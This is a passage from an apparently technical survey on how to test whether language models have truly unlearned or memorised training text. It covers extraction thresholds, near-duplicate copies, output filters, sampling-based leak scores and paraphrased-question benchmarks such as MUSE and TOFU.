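The same contrast appears in the probabilities, which the researchers computed for sampling from the 40 most probable tokens. To keep false alarms to about 0.1 percent, they could count a 10-token suffix as evidence of memory only if the model was almost certain to write it, with a threshold of 0.95. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold was 0.0000089, or about once in 112,000 attempts. After subtracting the false-alarm rate, the researchers counted 1.06 percent of the training passages as memorised using the short suffixes and 2.64 percent using the long ones. Long suffixes give fewer exact matches but reveal more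 memorisation, because unseen text almost never reaches even this low threshold. The cutoff of 0.001 that Cooper's earlier work used for 50-token suffixes is stricter than this false-alarm rate requires, but it would be far too low for 10-token suffixes.

The Wikipedia test also shows that a few contaminated controls can greatly lower the estimate of memorisation. A careful search found that 12 of the 5,000 supposedly unseen control passages contained text from before the cutoff. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest level the test allows, where a passage must beat every control.

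### The dispute over near-duplicates

Cooper and colleagues argue that some work, including Liu and colleagues' paper, wrongly treats extraction as unreliable evidence of memorisation. They object that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates of training text from the sequences they treated as unseen. On this view, a model trained on the Sixth Amendment with a comma missing has still seen the amendment, so when it completes the standard text, it does so from memory. Cooper and colleagues add that the failure of one extraction procedure has no bearing on claims that rest on another procedure and a threshold measured on unseen text.

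Liu and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They describe the surviving sequences as either "de facto members" of the training set under a looser definition or too simple to count. They also report that the completion test mostly agrees with membership in the training data. Their main complaint is about how membership is defined, since they argue that no single n reliably separates text in the training data from text outside it.

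The objection explains most of the 40 percent. It explains the last 1 percent less well, since few near-duplicates of ordinary prose could survive a rule that deletes every shared five-token run. But that 1 percent is mostly lists and repeated phrases. In a matched comparison, the model would also complete unseen lists of the same kind, so the threshold would rise and the test would be inconclusive for them.

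Templates are harder to classify. The neighbours that Liu and colleagues found for one deleted sequence were advertisements for custom essays that differed only in the essay's title. Whether such a page is a copy depends on how many edits one allows. Cooper and colleagues let the tester choose that number, and they allowed 5 edits in 50 tokens in their near-verbatim experiment. Liu and colleagues searched for neighbours with fewer than 20 edits. Some of the neighbours that explain their results would probably not count as copies under the limit of 5.

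For natural prose, Cooper and colleagues have the stronger argument. A model that gives a long and distinctive passage a much higher probability than comparable unseen text provides good evidence that it learned the words in training. But an unlearning test has to determine whether the model still remembers the words because of the forget set. Calibration cannot show this if the retain set contains a near-duplicate. The tester also has to search the retain set, allowing for small edits, or compare the model with a retrained one.

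### Partial matches in many outputs

Cooper and colleagues' most sensitive scores require the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only the text that a model writes. Their N-Gram Coverage Attack gives the model the start of a document and samples many continuations. For each one, it measures how much of the true continuation the model reproduced, counting only matching runs of at least a minimum length. It then takes the maximum, minimum, mean or median of these measurements. A high value suggests that the document was in the training data.

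The choice between the maximum and the median matters when a model produces a passage only occasionally. If it writes the ferry sentence once in fifty attempts and something unrelated the other 49 times, the maximum is 1 and the median is 0. Hallinan and colleagues favour the maximum because they consider accurate reproduction of an unseen text unlikely. Given the Wikipedia results, that assumption is safe for long runs but not for short ones.

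On WikiMIA, a benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles, the attack scored 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is chance. An earlier method that also needs only outputs scored 0.55. Hallinan and colleagues report that their attack often equals or beats methods that use the model's probabilities, and that it tends to improve with more samples. The attack may succeed partly because the model had more training text about the subjects of the old articles, since WikiMIA's training articles all date from before 2017 and its unseen ones from 2023 or later. The researchers acknowledge this problem and built a harder benchmark that compares old and new versions of the same articles.

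A score of 0.64 means that a random training passage outscores a random unseen one 64 percent of the time. That is too weak to decide whether a model remembers one particular passage, but it is a clear difference over thousands of passages. A test that counts only complete copies therefore misses information about training that partial overlap contains.

### The score an unlearned model should have

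Liu and colleagues' experiment also shows how a perfectly unlearned model would behave. If the 151,598 sequences are the forget set, the model trained after deleting exact copies is the retrained model that unlearning aims to match, and it still completes about 60,700 of the sequences. An unlearned model that completes none has suppressed more than retraining would. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning may not stop a model from producing a given text, even when it works as intended. A publisher who needs claim A, that the words do not appear, may need an output filter as well.

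The target score also depends on what counts as a copy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it falls from 40 percent to 1 percent as the deletion rule widens. The five-token rule removed 31 percent of the training data, although the sequences to be forgotten, counted once each, make up only about 0.02 percent of it. Few developers would delete that much to honour a removal request. Anyone who reports a retrained model's score should therefore say which near-duplicates were still in its training data.

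MUSE defines under-unlearning as a loss on the forget set that is still too low, and over-unlearning as one that is abnormally high. It uses these terms for the membership test, but the reasoning also applies to VerbMem, its score for verbatim memorization.

On MUSE News, NPO with training on the retain set scored 1.2, while the retrained model scored 20.8. Fluent English rarely scores as low as 1.2, because any two texts share common words. If an output and the true continuation are each 100 words long, that score means they share, on average, about one word in order. A model can score that low by stopping at once, repeating a single token or writing gibberish, but is unlikely to do so by writing a plausible news story. So a score far below the retrained model's is evidence that unlearning has made the model react abnormally to these prompts, not that it has forgotten more thoroughly.

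An average close to the target can mislead too. A model that copied 21 percent of the articles exactly and wrote gibberish for the rest would score about 21, almost the same as the retrained model. Comparing the two models passage by passage is safer. If the unlearned model completes a long passage and the retrained model does not, the unlearned model probably still remembers it.

Outside benchmarks, the tester usually has no retrained model for comparison, but can run the unlearned model on unseen text of the same kind and rank the deleted passage's score among the scores for that text. A score higher than nearly all of the others suggests that the model still remembers the passage, and a score lower than nearly all of them suggests suppression.

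## What the absence of a match shows

If an unlearned model's output has nothing in common with the deleted passage, the natural conclusion is that the model has forgotten it. The full argument is:

1. The model's output shares no n-grams with the passage.
2. If the model still remembered the passage, its output would have shared some.
3. Therefore, the model has forgotten the passage.

A negative n-gram test establishes that the model's sampled outputs did not match the passage. To conclude that the model has forgotten the passage, we must also assume that the test would have found a match if the model remembered it. That assumption depends on the tester's prompts, decoding rule and choice of n, and the absence of a match cannot show that it is true.

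### A filter that guarantees a clean result

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case in which premise 2 is false. The paper introduces an output filter called MemFree. Each time the model proposes a token, the filter checks whether the run of n tokens ending with it occurs in the training data. If it does, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to pick another. One lookup per token is enough because the filter has already checked every earlier run.

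The researchers stored the ten-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table in which a lookup always finds a stored item but sometimes also matches one that was never stored. A table of every ten-gram in the Pile would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only ten-grams that occur repeatedly, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text.

When the filter uses the full table, the model can never write ten consecutive tokens from its training data, so an n-gram test with n = 10 always gives a score of zero. But the filter doesn't change the weights, so the model has forgotten nothing and will write the same passages as before if someone switches the filter off.

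Suppose a filter blocks five-grams from the original and the model begins the ferry sentence. It can write "The Harrow Lane ferry" but not "left", so it takes another likely word, perhaps "sailed". It then writes "at ten past six", and the filter blocks "with". The result could be the edited copy scored earlier, which shares no five-grams with the original.

Real models behaved in much the same way. Ippolito and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models of several sizes 50 tokens of text from the Pile and had them write the next 50. With the filter on, the BLEU score between the output and the true continuation stayed near 0.6 for all sizes, higher than the edited ferry sentence's 0.48. The filter made the outputs less similar to the training text, and the scores are high partly because the researchers chose many passages that occur often in the Pile. Still, some outputs were copies that a reader would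 recognise at once, with a misspelling, a changed space or "&" for "and" where the filter had intervened.

Outsiders who test a company's chatbot can't turn off its filters, so they see only the text that the filters let through. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot already had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Training can have a similar effect within the model itself. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the passage's exact tokens, and much of that reduction can come from the model avoiding a word here and there.

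### How far a clean result should change belief

How much a clean result should count depends on how often the test would find a match in a model that remembers the passage. Let s be that probability. Let f be the probability of a match in a model that has forgotten the passage, and r the probability, before the test, that this model still remembers it. By Bayes' theorem, after a test that finds no match:

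P(remembers | no match) = r(1 − s) ÷ [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Suppose the tester thinks unlearning is as likely to have worked as not, so r is 0.5. The test looks for long matches, which almost never occur by accident, so f is close to zero. If the test detects only one in five models that retain the passage, s is 0.2, and finding no match lowers the probability that the model retains it from 50 percent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 percent. If the test detected 99 percent of such models, the probability would fall to about 1 percent. With the output filter on, s is zero and the probability stays at 50 percent.

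Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. If ten independent tests with s = 0.2 all found no match, the probability that the model retains the passage would fall to about 10 percent. But greedy decoding produces the same output each time, so running the same prompt ten times would leave the probability at 44 percent.

A value as low as 0.2 is plausible for s. In the beam-search study described earlier, Cooper and colleagues found that greedy decoding reproduced 0.61 percent of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly from OLMo 2 32B, while their search for near-verbatim copies found 2.57 percent to be extractable. Greedy exact matching found about a quarter as many, and the search itself misses some extractable passages. Nobody had applied unlearning to that model. Unlearning usually trains a model on the same text that the tester later uses as a prompt,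 which could make s even lower.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues go further and write that a failure to extract a passage is not evidence against memorisation. This is slightly too strong, since a clean result still lowers the probability of memorisation from 50 to 44 percent. But a tester who doesn't know s cannot tell whether a clean result lowers that probability by six percentage points or 49. The researchers' comparison with unseen text doesn't help, because it controls false alarms and does not measure how much memorised text the test misses.

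### Changing the prompt

An unlearning method may stop a model from reproducing a passage after one prompt but not after others. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model. They chose sequences for which the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They then applied three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning (which changes only a small share of the weights) and neuron pruning (which switches off selected units).

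For each sequence, the researchers wrote about 1,000 variations of the original prompt. Some added up to 20 more tokens of the true text to the end of the prompt or cut text from its beginning. Others replaced a single word with a similar one. The table shows how many tokens of the memorised text the unlearned models reproduced on average. For the variations, it uses the longest match that any of them produced.

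| Method | Original prompt | Moved boundary | Changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, varying the prompt raised the share of sequences that the model reproduced in full from 22 to 56 percent. With the original prompt, the model reproduced only about two in five of the sequences it could still write out completely. Pruning resisted the variations better, but often because the model had begun to repeat itself.

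Part of the increase comes from comparing the best of 1,000 attempts with a single attempt. Huang and colleagues also report no scores for the same variations on a model that had never seen the sequences, so some of the extra matching tokens may be ordinary prediction, especially when the prompt contained more of the text. But chance is unlikely to explain matches of 50 tokens. The results are from 2024 and from a tiny model, and the three methods do not include NPO, so the numbers don't apply to current methods. Huang and colleagues' explanation for the results is more general. They found that the model produces a memorised sequence when its hidden states reach a fairly abstract condition, and many different prompts can cause this. If they are right, training against one prompt is unlikely to be enough to stop the model from producing the sequence.

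Premise 2 therefore needs a set of prompts, and preferably one that the developer did not use in unlearning.

### One output or many

Suppose a model writes the passage with probability p each time someone samples a continuation. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability p that a single sample contains the passage is 0.01, the passage will appear at least once in 64 samples 47 percent of the time, and at least once in 300 samples 95 percent of the time. Greedy decoding may never produce it.

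In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues proposed reporting extraction this way, as the number of attempts needed to reach a given chance of success. Their example resembles the *Gatsby* passage earlier. Pythia 12B ranked one token of a memorised suffix second and all the others first, so greedy decoding missed the suffix. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens produced it 16.2 percent of the time, so 17 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once.

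A greedy output without a match shows only that at least one token of the true text was not the model's first choice. That token's probability can be as high as one half, and if the model is almost certain of all the other tokens, the probability of the whole passage can also be close to one half.

Clean samples are more informative. If n samples contain no match, the tester can be 95 percent confident that p, the probability of a match in any one sample, is below about 3/n. If p were higher, at least one match would have appeared at least 95 percent of the time. The limit is 4.6 percent after 64 clean samples and 0.03 percent after the ten thousand attempts in the earlier ferry example. It applies only to one prompt and one set of sampling options, so it is a weaker claim than "the model has forgotten the passage".

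A tester with access to the model's probabilities can compute p directly, as described earlier. This removes the uncertainty about decoding, but not about other prompts or slightly altered copies. Testers of commercial models often have to rely on samples.

### Leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, applied the same idea to unlearning benchmarks. They sample k answers to each question about the forget set, score each answer, and keep the highest score:

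Leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k independent samples. If an answer scores 1 when it leaks and 0 when it doesn't, Leak@k for a single question is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sample leaks. To reduce noise, the researchers drew 200 samples per question and averaged the maximum score over all possible sets of k samples.

The score can be ROUGE-L or any other score between 0 and 1. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether the answer implies the true one, because word overlap gave high scores to wrong answers. The TOFU results therefore measure the content of the answers more than their wording. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors in the forget set.

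| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the leaking answers to the forget set, and trains against them too.

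For most of the methods, the score rises steeply with the number of samples. It would rise faster if the model were equally likely to leak the answer to every question. With a probability of 0.206 for each question, NPO's score would reach 0.975 after 16 samples. It reaches only 0.558, so the model must leak some answers often and others hardly ever.

On MUSE News, ROUGE-L recall on short answers rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128 for the model unlearned with NPO, and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model. Unlearning seems to have removed a good part of the content when judged by one sample, but the two models score almost the same with 128.

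The sampling options also matter. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and top-p restricts it to the fewest most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With both set to 0.2 on TOFU, more samples hardly raised the score. Raising the temperature to 1 made little difference, but raising top-p to 1 did, even at the low temperature. This makes sense because a top-p of 0.2 excludes every token but the most probable one whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2. Sampling then becomes greedy decoding, so drawing 128 samples with these options tests little more than drawing one.

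### Lucky guesses

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost no existing method achieves real forgetting. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, because the model retrained without data on the 20 authors still scores 0.622 with 128 samples. Some questions about an invented novelist have only a few plausible answers, so 128 samples will include many of them.

In one of their examples from MUSE News, the question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. The retrained model produced meaningless codes under greedy decoding, but at least one of 64 samples said the new route would be 669. The model had not been trained on the article, but 669 is easy to guess because it is close to 666.

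The right baseline for the best of 128 samples from an unlearned model is therefore the best of 128 from the retrained model. NPO scores 0.745, which is 0.123 above that baseline, and gradient difference scores 0.213 above it. These differences are evidence that the two models still remember something, but guessing could account for the rest of their scores. BLUR-NPO scores slightly below the retrained model, so this measure gives no evidence that it remembers more than it should.

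RULE scores 0.041 without damaging the model's answers about the other 180 authors, so it is a good way to keep content out of the output. But it fails claim B because its score is far below the retrained model's.

The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. The researchers also computed Leak@k for the four-option biology questions in WMDP. A model that chose at random would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts 99 percent of the time. Their results for free-form answers are more convincing because guessing is harder, and there too a model unlearned with RMU leaked more when sampling was more random.

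The same difficulty arises whenever testers try harder to make a model reproduce text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a recent paper which reported that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. According to Cooper, the paper counted matches that were too short, used prompts that may have given away some of the text, and did not run the same procedure on books the model had never seen. Using more prompts and samples raises s, the chance of catching a model that remembers, but it also raises f, so testers need to run the same procedure on the baseline.

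### Copies with small changes

Premise 2 can also fail when the model reproduces the passage with small errors. Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that, even without a filter, counting close copies as well as exact ones could double the number of passages a model appeared to have memorised. They defined a close copy as an output with a BLEU score above 0.75, and warned that a human reader might not always agree with that cutoff.

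In their beam-search study, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five edits in a 50-token suffix and found that 4,324 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable from Llama 2 70B. For 1,606 of these, the probability of the exact text was below the threshold of 0.001, so a test for exact copies would have missed more than a third.

In 1,289 cases, the probability of the exact text was zero. This can happen because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If one token of Fitzgerald's text ranks 41st, the model can never write the exact suffix under that rule, however well it has memorized the rest, but it may still write a close copy in more than 85 percent of attempts. Many of the differences are trivial. In one case, the model put a space after the dash in "money—that", and its probability of writing a near-verbatim copy was 0.777.

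Looser matching usually produces more false positives, but when the researchers ran the same search on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after OLMo 2's training, they found almost no near-verbatim copies. So at this length, allowing five edits finds more memorised text with few false positives.

These results are a serious problem for exact matching and a smaller one for n-gram matching. Five edits leave at least 45 of the 50 tokens unchanged, in no more than six separate runs, so at least one run has eight or more tokens. A test with n = 8 would therefore detect any of these copies that the model wrote during the test. A test with n = 10 could miss some.

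Larger changes are harder to detect, because detecting them requires a shorter n, which also matches common phrases. All of these measurements come from models that had not undergone unlearning. Unlearning seems likely to shift probability from the exact text to near-copies, since it penalises the exact tokens, but the beam-search study did not test this.

### Memorised text that nobody can elicit

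A passage can be memorised without being extractable. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues estimated how much such text whole books contain.

One of the books was Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers moved through the novel in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability it assigned to the next 50. They did the same with *The Secret of Secrets*, which Brown published in 2025, after the model's training data ends. They removed text in the newer book that came from older sources and used the highest remaining probability, about 10⁻²¹, as the threshold for memorisation.

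The threshold is very small, but a 50-token suffix reaches it if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.38. No suffix in the unseen novel exceeded it. In *The Da Vinci Code*, suffixes above the threshold covered 68.5 percent of the text.

Hardly any of the text near the threshold could appear in an output in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers gave 100,000 attempts as an example of a realistic limit. To have a 95 percent chance of appearing within that limit, a suffix needs an average probability of about 0.81 per token. By that standard, 12.3 percent of the novel is extractable word for word, and at least 18.7 percent with up to five edits.

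So even if a tester sampled every part of the book 100,000 times, far more than most people would, they would find only about 18% of the memorised text in its exact wording. This makes s about 0.18, close to the value in the Bayesian example.

The figure of 68.5 percent depends on a single comparison book, and the method gives no false-alarm rate. But the figure doesn't depend much on the threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000, 55.6 percent of the novel still passed. The method also doesn't find memorisation in every book. It gave 53.3 percent for *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing for Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*.

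A developer could reply that none of this matters for claim A, which requires only that the model does not output the wording, if no user will ever see the text. This is correct for text near the threshold. If a billion people each gave the model the right prompt a thousand times a day for a century, the chance that any of them would see a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is less than one in 10,000. Text with a probability of one in a million is also beyond the limit of 100,000 attempts, but a popular service might well produce it if many people used the right prompt. A developer who relies on this reply therefore has to say how many attempts it covers.

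The reply also has some legal support. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy, and American courts have not yet ruled on the question. Their earlier paper with other researchers, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025), notes that a copy inside a model may matter to copyright law even if there is no practical way to extract it. A rights holder who has the book can detect such a copy by computing probabilities, but someone without the book could not use the model to read it.

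The reply is weaker when the developer publishes the weights, because people who have them don't have to rely on sampling. Cooper and colleagues used a deterministic procedure to get Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Anyone with the weights can also try relearning, which may raise the probability of a passage that no realistic number of samples would reveal.

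## Asking for the content in other words

A model that never produces the ferry sentence may still output, when asked, that the ferry carried a piano. Comparing its continuations with the passage won't reveal this, so testers also question the unlearned model. They can vary the wording of the question, the wordings they accept as a correct answer, and the fact they ask for.

A tester can vary the wording of the question, the answers accepted, and the detail asked about. The question might be "What had nobody paid for on the Harrow Lane ferry?" or "Which item aboard the Harrow Lane boat was still unpaid?" The tester might accept only the words "a piano", or also "an upright that somebody still owed money on". The question might instead be about the goats or the departure time, and a model that fails to answer "a piano" may still give the right number of goats. Most published tests vary only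 one or two of these three things.

### Scoring an answer

KnowMem, short for knowledge memorisation, is the MUSE score for content. For the News articles, GPT-4 wrote 100 questions with short reference answers. The tester puts them to the model and averages an overlap score:

KnowMem = 100 × average of ROUGE-L(model's answer, reference answer)

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the recall version, which is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in order in the model's answer. KnowMem therefore varies the fact but still counts shared words. One question is how many candidates stood in Selby and Ainsty, and the reference answer is "13 candidates". In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) report that a model unlearned with their method, MASC, replied "12 candidates". This wrong answer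 has a recall of 0.5, while the correct reply "thirteen" would score zero.

To compute a paraphrased-question score, the tester rewords the question and keeps the reference answer. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used a GPT model to reword every question in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors and general facts. For example, "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" became "In which location is the Eiffel Tower situated?" The tester can then score the model's answers by word overlap or by meaning.

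Entailment scoring accepts other wordings of the answer. A classifier trained to recognise when one sentence implies another scores the model's answer 1 if it implies the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference is "nobody had paid for the piano", then "the piano's bill was still open" scores 1. "Nobody had paid for one of the instruments" scores 0, because the instrument might not be the piano.

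With judge scoring, the tester gives the question, the reference and the model's answer to a large language model and asks for a grade. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The reference is a 22-word sentence that repeats most of the question and ends with "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". An unlearned model wrote a similar sentence ending with "Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary". That answer has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.59, while the correct name alone would score only 0.14. A competent judge would give the wrong name 0 and the correct name 1.

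The judge's instructions also affect the result. Choi and colleagues asked the judge whether the two answers convey the same meaning and allowed only two scores, 0 for contradiction and 1 for entailment. "I don't know" neither contradicts the reference nor implies it, so the instructions don't determine which score it should get.

### The gap on MUSE News

Reisizadeh and Ruan's group, which also introduced Leak@k, measured both wording and content on MUSE News. In the table below, SAM is NPO with an extra step meant to keep small weight changes from undoing the unlearning, and SURE is another recent method.

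| Model | Wording (VerbMem) | Answers (KnowMem) | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 53.4 | 42.0 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 40.3 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 40.7 |

NPO removed nearly all the overlap with the articles' wording but lowered the KnowMem score by only about a third. With SAM and SURE, VerbMem fell to 0.0, but the models still scored 42.3 and 38.7 on questions about the same articles. A tester who checked only the wording would have concluded that unlearning had succeeded completely.

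Only part of the remaining 41.3 should count as a failure. The table has no retrained model, but the original MUSE paper reports a KnowMem of 33.1 for one, and Di Gennaro and colleagues measured 32.6. A retrained model probably scores this high because some answers are easy to guess and because the News articles were divided at random, so the retain set may contain other reports of the same events. The original model scored about 31 points above a retrained one, and NPO removed 22 of those points and SURE 25.

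That leaves NPO about 8 points above the retrained model and SURE about 6. With only 100 questions, a score near 40 has a standard error of up to 5 points, so SURE's excess could be due to chance. Gradient difference scores about 20 points above the retrained model, so it clearly leaves the model with information from the articles that the retrained model lacks.

However, NPO seems to have achieved less than this comparison implies. In the column for retained answers, its score fell from 55.2 to 41.8, or by 24 percent, while the retrained model's score stayed at 55. If NPO had made the model 24 percent worse at all news questions, KnowMem on the deleted articles would have dropped to about 48 without any targeted forgetting, and only the remaining drop of about 7 points would be specific to those articles. This correction is rough because the damage need not be equal on both sets, but a KnowMem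 score near the target is weak evidence of forgetting when retained answers have also worsened.

The same problem affects methods that score below the target. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' experiments on MUSE News, MASC scored 19.4 on KnowMem and gradient difference scored 25.3, both below the retrained model's 32.6. But they scored only 23.1 and 34.4 on retained answers, against 55.3 for the retrained model.

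The settings affect the result as much as the method does. Gradient difference has a KnowMem of 53.4 in the table above, 31.0 in the original MUSE paper and 25.3 in Di Gennaro and colleagues' runs. A claim that a method does or doesn't remove content therefore applies only to the training run that was tested.

### Rewording the questions

Unlearning on TOFU usually trains the model on the exact questions used to test it. Choi and colleagues tested whether the effect of unlearning carries over to new wordings of those questions. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and chose each method's settings using the original questions. The table gives the percentage of forget-set answers that the judge accepted for a forget set of two authors (40 questions). BLUR treats forgetting and retaining as nested optimisation problems, while PDU maximises forgetting subject to a limit on the damage to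 retained answers.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 |

PDU's score more than quadruples when the questions are reworded. The original model scores lower on reworded questions, probably because it had learned specific pairs of questions and answers, so the raw increase understates the change. As a share of the original model's score, PDU's score rises from 10 percent on the original questions to 73 percent on the reworded ones. BLUR's rises from 44 to 98 percent, so its unlearning made almost no difference once the wording changed.

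Results vary more for larger forget sets. With ten authors, PDU scored 59.0 percent on reworded questions, close to the original model's 61.5 percent. With twenty authors, it scored about 1 percent with either wording. SAUL, Choi and colleagues' method, stayed at or below 1.5 percent on reworded questions for all three sizes. So unlearning can carry over to new wordings, but a good result on the original questions doesn't guarantee that it will.

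Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use a stricter test that takes the worst result over several paraphrases. For each question, they judge the answer to every paraphrase. They also judge the answers that the model gives when a few question-and-answer pairs from the retain set come first in the prompt, which might prompt it to recall more. The highest grade counts:

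Worst-case score = max over all paraphrases, with and without the extra examples, of judge(answer)

The table compares this score with extraction strength, which depends on how much of the true answer the tester has to supply before the model completes it exactly. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 authors in the forget set. SatImp and ATWU are unlearning methods that give some tokens more weight than others. ATWU, the researchers' own method, learns which tokens carry the facts.

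| Model | Extraction strength | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.979 | 99.5 |
| NPO | 0.129 | 51.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.077 | 30.5 |
| SatImp | 0.035 | 21.2 |
| RMU | 0.033 | 12.8 |
| ATWU | 0.033 | 4.8 |

The last three methods have almost identical extraction strength. A model would score 0.033 if it could predict only the final full stop of a 30-token answer, so the exact-match test has nothing more to detect. But under the worst-case test, the judge accepts more than four times as many answers from SatImp as from ATWU.

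As with Leak@k, taking the maximum gives the model more chances to guess. Yüce and colleagues' tables include no retrained model, so we don't know what worst-case score a model never trained on the authors would get. Their results are good evidence about which methods leave more behind, but weaker evidence about how much any one method leaves.

Errors by the judge can also accumulate. Yüce and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini with human annotators on 440 answers and found that they agreed on about 96 percent. The judge wrongly accepted eight answers and wrongly rejected seven. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2 percent of incorrect answers, and a tester grades ten answers to each question and counts the question as correct if the judge accepts any of them. A model that knows nothing would still score 18 percent, assuming the errors are independent. The problem seems to be smaller here, since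 a method called JensUn had a worst-case score of only 2.0. But JensUn also made the model highly repetitive, and a judge can easily reject repetitive answers.

Rewording the questions is much less useful if the tester still scores the answers by word overlap. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on TOFU, then unlearned part of it with SimNPO or MASC. Before training on TOFU, the 7-billion-weight model could not have contained information about the invented authors, yet it had a ROUGE score of 0.43 on the original questions and 0.41 on paraphrased ones. After unlearning, the researchers' fitted curves give scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 for every model size and both kinds of question. Overlap at that level can't show whether a model retains any information about the authors.

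The same experiment suggests that memorising wording and learning content are partly separate, because scores on the original questions grew faster with model size than scores on paraphrases. According to the fitted curves, a model ten times as large would score 1.86 times as high on the original questions but only 1.29 times as high on the paraphrases. Some of this growth may not come from memorisation, since scores before training on TOFU also roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models.

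### Removing the wording and keeping the facts

A correct answer about the deleted text doesn't always show that unlearning failed, because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. If a local newspaper in the retain set reported the unpaid piano, the retrained model could answer questions about it, and an unlearned model that couldn't would have lost something it was supposed to keep.

This happens on MUSE Books, where the retrained model has a KnowMem of 28.9, partly because it was trained on the fan wiki. SAUL's KnowMem is 0.77, which Choi and colleagues present as the strongest forgetting among the methods they compare. But a model that had read only the wiki would know much more about Harry Potter, and SAUL scores 48.3 on retained answers, against the retrained model's 74.5. MASC is much closer to the retrained model on content, scoring 30.9 on the novels and 65.3 on retained answers,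 against 30.3 and 68.7 for the retrained model in the same experiments. MASC's VerbMem of 0.9 is still far below the retrained model's 14.5, so it suppresses the wording more than retraining would.

Sometimes the developer wants the model to keep the facts even if the deleted text was their only source. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) argue that copyright agreements increasingly focus on particular expressions and not on the ideas behind them. Their method is meant to stop a model from reproducing the Harry Potter novels but still let it answer questions about them.

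In the main experiments, Obliviate targets every sixth token in the text. At each target, it takes the model's ten most probable tokens, removes the true one and rescales the others so that their probabilities add up to 1. It then trains the model towards this new distribution. Suppose that, after "eleven goats and a", the model gives "piano" a probability of 0.90, "harmonium" 0.06 and "harp" 0.04. If "piano" is the true token, the new targets are 0.6 for "harmonium" and 0.4 for "harp". At all other positions, Obliviate trains the model to keep its old probabilities. It skips any token to which the model gives a probability of 1, because there is no sensible replacement.

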